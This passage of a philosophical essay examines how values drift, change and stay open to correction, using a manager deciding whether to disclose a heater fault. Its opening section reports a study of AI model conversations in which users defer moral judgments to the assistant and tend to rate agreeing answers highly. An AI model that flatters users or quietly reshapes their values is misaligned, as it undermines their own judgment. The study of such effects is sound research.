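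The study found no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample. Sharma and colleagues warn against concluding much from this, because the study could detect such distortion only if users expressed regret in the same conversation. People may realise only years later, or never, that they have lost touch with their values.

The researchers therefore also looked for conversations with the potential for distortion, in which users handed moral judgments over to the assistant. According to a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the potential was severe in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate in about 1 in 210 and mild in about 1 in 70. Users asked questions such as "am I wrong?" and usually accepted the answer rather than resisting pressure.

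The study's definition of actual distortion has the same weakness as the endorsement test. If an assistant talked Mara out of her concern for the customers and she never missed it, this would not count as distortion. The definition might also count a correction as distortion. Suppose the assistant persuaded her to order the recall, the firm failed, and she wrote bitterly that the assistant had talked her into something that wasn't her. Her regret might show that the recall had betrayed her values, or only that she had lost more than she expected.

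The ratings also mostly leave out the problem of choosing critics who agree. Under the instructions, merely endorsing a value judgment the user has already made does not count as potential distortion. That is reasonable for a study of whether AI replaces people's values, but an assistant that agreed with Mara every evening that the firm comes first could do a lot to keep her from revising her values.

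In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of approving ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of regretting a value judgment or an action. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, but the pattern suggests that Mara's satisfaction after talking to an adviser is a poor guide to whether she should go back.

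### Shared inquiry and the mob

Advice from a group raises a further problem, because its members influence each other. Lenman gives examples of bad ways to form beliefs, such as deciding that a woman is a witch because everyone around you is shouting it, or accepting something because it will make you popular or because Stalin has declared it. A realist can say these methods are bad because they don't track the truth. Lenman rejects independent moral facts, so he has to explain without them how moral inquiry differs from mob psychology.

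Lenman begins with trial by combat. If you and I disagree about whether I wronged you, it would be stupid to settle it with a fight, because winning depends on strength and skill, which have nothing to do with the dispute. He then describes Ian, who at thirteen bullies a boy called Mark and pays attention mainly to how funny Mark's reactions are. Two years later, Ian pays attention to how Mark felt and is ashamed. Lenman calls this an improvement because Ian's judgment now responds to the right things.

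Lenman accepts the objection that this is just moralising, since he has to decide for himself which things are the right ones. In his view, the study of how to form moral beliefs well is mostly part of ethics. He also admits that his proposed inquiry, in which people look for ways of living together that all can accept, depends on a desire that someone might lack. It therefore gives Wholehearted Mara no reason to join in.

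His answer suggests a practical check for Divided Mara. Suppose twelve managers meet in her father's office and vote to say nothing about the fault. She can ask whether they would have voted differently if the burns had been worse or the recall cheaper, and whether they would have done so if her father had left the room. If the result would have changed only in his absence, she can learn a lot about her father from the vote but very little about the fault.

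She can apply the same check to people who take Tom's side. If he posts his story online and ten thousand strangers call her a monster, they may be right that she should have warned him. But if most of them are repeating his post and would have been just as angry about a harmless fault, they are not ten thousand independent critics. She would learn more from another customer who had never heard of Tom and wrote that the heater had burned her too.

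## How values change over time

Suppose a letter from another burned customer persuades Divided Mara that she ought to care much more about the people who own her heaters. She may feel no different the next morning. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, points out that a person can conclude that she ought to value something without yet valuing it. Valuing involves feelings and motives as well as judgments, and deciding that she ought to feel something does not usually produce the feeling.

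Frankfurt agrees that nobody can love at will, but he thinks people can sometimes influence love indirectly, by taking steps that make it more or less likely to develop or last. Mara can't decide to care about her customers, but she could answer the complaints line every Friday and see whether she starts to care. He adds that sometimes nothing works. He also says that "love comes and it goes" even within a single life, and this can happen when nobody is trying to change it.

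### Four routes

People's values change in at least four ways, which often overlap:

| Route | What starts it | What the person controls | When she endorses the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | She notices a conflict or has a doubt | What she examines and what she concludes | Often before her feelings follow |
| Drift | Her work, company or habits change slightly | Very little, unless she notices | Afterwards, if she notices at all |
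| Events | Something happens that she did not choose | Mainly how she responds | Afterwards, or never |
| Aspiration | She glimpses a value she does not yet have | What she practises and whom she learns from | Partly at the start, fully only at the end |

Reflection often has to continue through practice. Suppose Mara concludes that she should care more and then takes over the complaints line. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) calls this self-cultivation, in which a person becomes a more coherent version of who she already was.

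Values may change most often by drift. Moland observes that many commitments, if not most, change without any moment of decision, as when a new romance leaves less time for an old friend and the friendship fades. Frankfurt's account of caring may explain why drift is hard to notice. The wish to revive a fading concern is part of the caring, so it will probably fade too. If Mara's concern for her customers halves over five years, her wish to restore it may halve as well. An old friend who sees her once a year might notice the change before she does.

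An event can also change what someone values suddenly. If one of the heaters burned Mara's nephew, she might care about the fault by that evening. She would not have chosen this change, but she could later ask whether she endorses it now that she knows its cause, as she would with any influence she had not noticed at the time.

### A minister loses his faith

Moland uses John Updike's novel *In the Beauty of the Lilies* to test Korsgaard's account of commitment. Clarence Wilmot, a middle-aged Presbyterian minister, is standing in his rectory wondering whether it is too hot for his jacket when he feels the last of his faith leave him. He has not been deliberating about his faith. Soon he can't comfort dying parishioners, and his voice fails during sermons. He leaves the ministry, works in a department store, sells encyclopedias door to door, and dies of tuberculosis.

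Some of this supports Korsgaard, since Clarence has lost the identity that gave him reasons to act and keeps going only by finding another one, however thin. But Korsgaard writes as if a reflective self stood above a person's commitments and could shed them. Moland argues that this misdescribes how people give commitments up, even when they do so deliberately. A doctor may quit because she dislikes managed health care and wants shorter hours. Her reasons depend on circumstances she happens to be in, and it is unclear how a self detached from all such circumstances could weigh them. Other commitments, such as a friendship that fades, seem to end without anyone choosing to end them.

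Clarence's sudden change looks most like shedding a commitment. Yet when he tries to understand it, he thinks about his father, who wanted him to be a minister, about his years at the seminary, and about how he dealt with earlier doubts. He looks for the explanation in who he is rather than asking what a neutral judge would conclude.

Moland adds that the reflective self's ideals must be either general or specific. A general ideal, such as treating everyone with respect, can stay the same after a friendship ends, but it gives little guidance on how much a particular friend should matter. An ideal specific enough to settle that will change as the person's life changes.

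This is a good objection to a self that really exists apart from its commitments, but Korsgaard denies that she is describing such a self, and Moland acknowledges that Korsgaard's later lectures put the point more cautiously. So Korsgaard does not have to say that reflection caused Clarence's loss of faith. She can say that he still had to decide what to do about it, and decided to leave the ministry. But this leaves her with less to say about change, because her test applies to the motives a person already has, and much of what happened to Clarence was a change in those motives.

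Clarence also finds it easier to explain his doubt than to justify it. His father's ambitions may explain why Clarence's faith was weak, but they do not show that there is no God.

### Reflection that changes the person reflecting

If no detached self chooses a person's values, perhaps people who reflect on their values are just finding out what they are actually like. Frankfurt leans toward this view, since he thinks people can be wrong about what they love.

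In *Seeing more whole*, Carlsmith argues that reflection also helps to make the self it examines. He calls this the "being-and-becoming dance" and admits that he has no rigorous account of it. In his main example, a person eating pork chops hears about a man who keeps a dog in a cramped crate and plans to slaughter it. She is horrified, but when she remembers that farms treat pigs in much the same way, she feels nothing. She wonders whether she only responds to soft fur, but the thought of a hippo in a crate upsets her too. The best explanation she eventually finds is that she cares about the animals that people around her taught her to care about.

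She could stop there and report that she does not care about pigs. Or she could look again, perhaps by sitting on the concrete next to the crate and paying attention to what is happening to the pig. Carlsmith thinks that looking again is more than finding out how she reacts to a new stimulus, because she is letting the pig have more influence on what she becomes.

Even if she still feels nothing, Carlsmith says she can put down the pork chop because the pig suffers. If she does, it will have been true all along that something in her could be moved by its suffering, and he counts this as caring even without the feeling. He accepts that there are limits, since nobody can come to love eating bricks by announcing that they do.

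Callard would presumably reply that a person who feels nothing has not finished acquiring the value. This disagreement may not matter much to Mara's customers, who need a warning more than her sympathy. But a policy with no feeling behind it may be harder to keep up once it becomes expensive.

On Carlsmith's view, Divided Mara can't excuse herself by treating "the firm matters more to me" as a finding that settles whether to disclose the fault, because what she does about the fault will help determine whether that is true. But the same reasoning applies if she hides the fault for good. It will then have been true that the burns did not matter much to her. So Carlsmith explains how she takes part in settling her own values, but not which way of settling them would be a correction.

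### The dilemma of self-creation

If people partly make themselves, they must do it with the selves they already have. Callard develops this into a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson's attack on moral responsibility. Suppose Wholehearted Mara comes to care about her customers.

1. Her new concern either follows from the values she had before or does not.
2. If it follows, perhaps because customers buy more from a firm that cares about them, she has only worked out what her loyalty already required. She has found a new means and kept the same end.
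3. If it does not follow, nothing she valued gave her a reason to adopt it. It came from luck or from outside, so she has changed but has not changed herself.
4. Either way, she has not given herself a new value.

Suppose Mara despised sympathy, then found that her loyalty to the firm required it. Overcoming her contempt would be a real change. But the discovery alone doesn't explain why she gave up the contempt rather than the loyalty. If she did so because the loyalty mattered more to her, she was relying on her old values. If she had no basis for choosing, her choice was arbitrary.

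A person can correct herself by working out what she is already committed to, without creating anything new. Divided Mara therefore need not worry much about this argument, which threatens someone who would have to acquire a value she entirely lacks.

### Acting on a reason one only partly grasps

Callard answers that people often have an inkling of a value and act to grasp it better. Her usual example is a student in a music appreciation class who wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. The student pinches herself to stay awake at the symphony and cares what her teacher thinks of her. She relies on people who already love classical music, and she can't explain to her own satisfaction why she is doing any of this.

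Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic". Part of it rests on what she already wants, such as a good grade. Only the music lover she hopes to become could fully state the rest. In his dilemma, Strawson assumes that if the old values and the new ones are connected, the old ones must be the source of the new. Callard argues instead that the later self sets the standard, and that the student's present efforts are better or worse attempts to meet it. This does not require the future to cause the past, because the student's present desires cause her actions. Callard also points out that although Neurath's sailors can never leave their boat, they can gradually turn a rowboat into a warship.

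*Proleptic Reasons*, an earlier paper by Callard, argues that proleptic reasons are not internal reasons, because learning to value something is not a way of satisfying values one already has. So an anti-realist who accepts Williams's argument can't simply adopt her answer.

She may not need to. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that people who acquire new values need a special kind of reason. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it, because it cleared his mind and got him outside. As he kept running, it became easier, and he began to enjoy things he had not noticed before, such as his control over his fatigue. He had enough ordinary reasons to run at each stage, although the reasons changed. Katsafanas also thinks it is normal to act without fully understanding one's aim. For example, a man arguing with a friend about who is at fault may not see that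 jealousy is driving him. The music student can at least say that people she respects value music and that she is trying to understand why. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* also complains that Callard's examples are oddly joyless, since her aspirants respect their pursuits but have no desire to engage in them.

If Katsafanas is right, the dilemma has a simpler solution. The runner's old reasons supported running, and by running he acquired a value that those reasons did not imply. He had been trying to enjoy running, so he did not acquire the value by accident. Callard would object that explaining each run separately leaves out what he was working towards. But he can state that aim in ordinary terms. Callard's account seems more useful when people can hardly say what they want.

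Neither account explains what makes the new value an improvement. *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, the next chapter of Callard's book, argues that people cannot learn what is not there, so no one can aspire to be a gangster if a gangster's life has no value. Suppose Divided Mara is ashamed of her soft heart and sets out to become as hard as her father. She has an inkling of something admirable in him. She copies his manner, wants his approval and forces herself to throw complaints away unread. Ten years later, she says this is what she had wanted all along.

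Mara's efforts look just like the music student's. A realist can say that there was nothing to learn in her father's hardness, whatever Mara now thinks. An anti-realist can say this too, but only from her own standpoint, and Mara's father can say the same about kindness from his. Without realism, Callard may be able to explain how someone acquires a new value for a reason, but not how that person could tell whether she has learned something or talked herself into it.

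### Approval at every step

Mara could also become hard without intending to. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates the danger with an imaginary Gandhi. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. Then he gets the same offer again. Suppose that at every stage Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to 5 per cent more murderous than he currently is. The original Gandhi plans to stop after five pills, but the Gandhi who has taken five is willing to take five more, and this continues until he goes on a killing rampage.

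A person can correctly judge each change in her values by the standards she holds at the time, yet end up with values her original self would reject. Suppose her concern for something falls by *s* points a year, and at any time she accepts a future self whose concern is at most *d* points below her current level. She will approve of every yearly change if *s* is no greater than *d*. But after *n* years her concern has fallen by *ns* points, and her original self rejects the result once *ns* is greater than *d*.

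Suppose Mara's concern for her customers starts at 100 and falls by 6 points a year, and that at any time she accepts a future self whose concern is up to 10 points below her current level. Mara today accepts the Mara of next year, at 94, who accepts the Mara of the year after, at 88. But Mara today finds the Mara at 88 unacceptable, and the Mara of ten years from now, at 40, would horrify her.

It is not obvious which Mara's judgment should count. The latest Mara would call the hardening progress, so her approval is weak evidence that it was. But if the earliest Mara's judgment always decided, Wholehearted Mara could never improve by softening a little every year, because she now regards the person she would become as weak. Frankfurt's view seems to give each Mara authority over her own decisions and none over the others', which is consistent but provides no way to compare the Maras.

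Which Mara is the better judge seems to depend more on what each understands than on which came first. A music lover can usually remember being bored by a symphony, but her earlier self could not have said what it was like to love one. So we might ask the hardened Mara to argue for her old concern as she would have argued for it then. If she can describe what the burns do to people and still thinks she used to be sentimental, her opinion has some weight. But if she can say only that she used to be soft, she probably no longer understands the concern she is judging.

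This test is not conclusive, since a person can describe something well even if she no longer cares about it. Two possible future versions of Mara might also both pass the test and still disagree, if reflection can lead to more than one endpoint.

### Staying open to correction

Someone who suspects she may be wrong, or may drift, can try to keep her future mistakes correctable. Wholehearted Mara has good reason to do this for her business plans but no reason to do it for her devotion to the firm. Divided Mara has reason to do it for both.

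Mara could stay somewhat ambivalent so that she can keep questioning each concern from the standpoint of the other. That would be uncomfortable and slow, and people can't learn some values half-heartedly. Callard's aspirants have to resist the temptation to give up, and a student who walked out whenever an opera bored her would never find out what other people hear in it. If Mara held back from everything so that she could still change her mind, she might never learn enough to correct her values.

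She could also keep her critics. She would be tempted to stop inviting them as she hardened, so it would help if some were difficult to remove, such as an outside safety auditor with a long contract. But the contract would also make it difficult to remove an auditor who turned out to have poor judgment.

Avoiding irreversible commitments seems sensible, but some values are available only to people who make them. If Mara shreds the complaints file, she won't be able to consult it later to find out what happened. However, Callard notes that we can't comprehend the value of raising a child before starting a family, and nobody can have a child on a trial basis. Waiting can also have irreversible effects, since some of the burns will leave permanent scars.

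Sometimes a commitment is also the best protection against drift. Alexander suggests that before taking the first pill, Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi takes more than five. He could then collect five million dollars for his charity, which would get nothing if he refused every pill. After five pills, he will want to raise his limit to ten, but an arrangement strong enough to stop him would also stop someone who had changed his mind for good reasons. Mara could similarly give Ruth, the retired safety inspector, a signed account of the fault to publish if there is no recall within a year, but this would bind Mara just as tightly if she learned in the meantime that the heaters were safe.

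Mara might do better to commit to a procedure instead of a conclusion. She could promise to go through the complaints file with Ruth every January and explain what she had done about each letter. She would be free to change her mind, but only after looking at the evidence. This promise would protect her less than committing to a conclusion, since if she had hardened enough, she could read every letter aloud and explain herself fluently without being moved.
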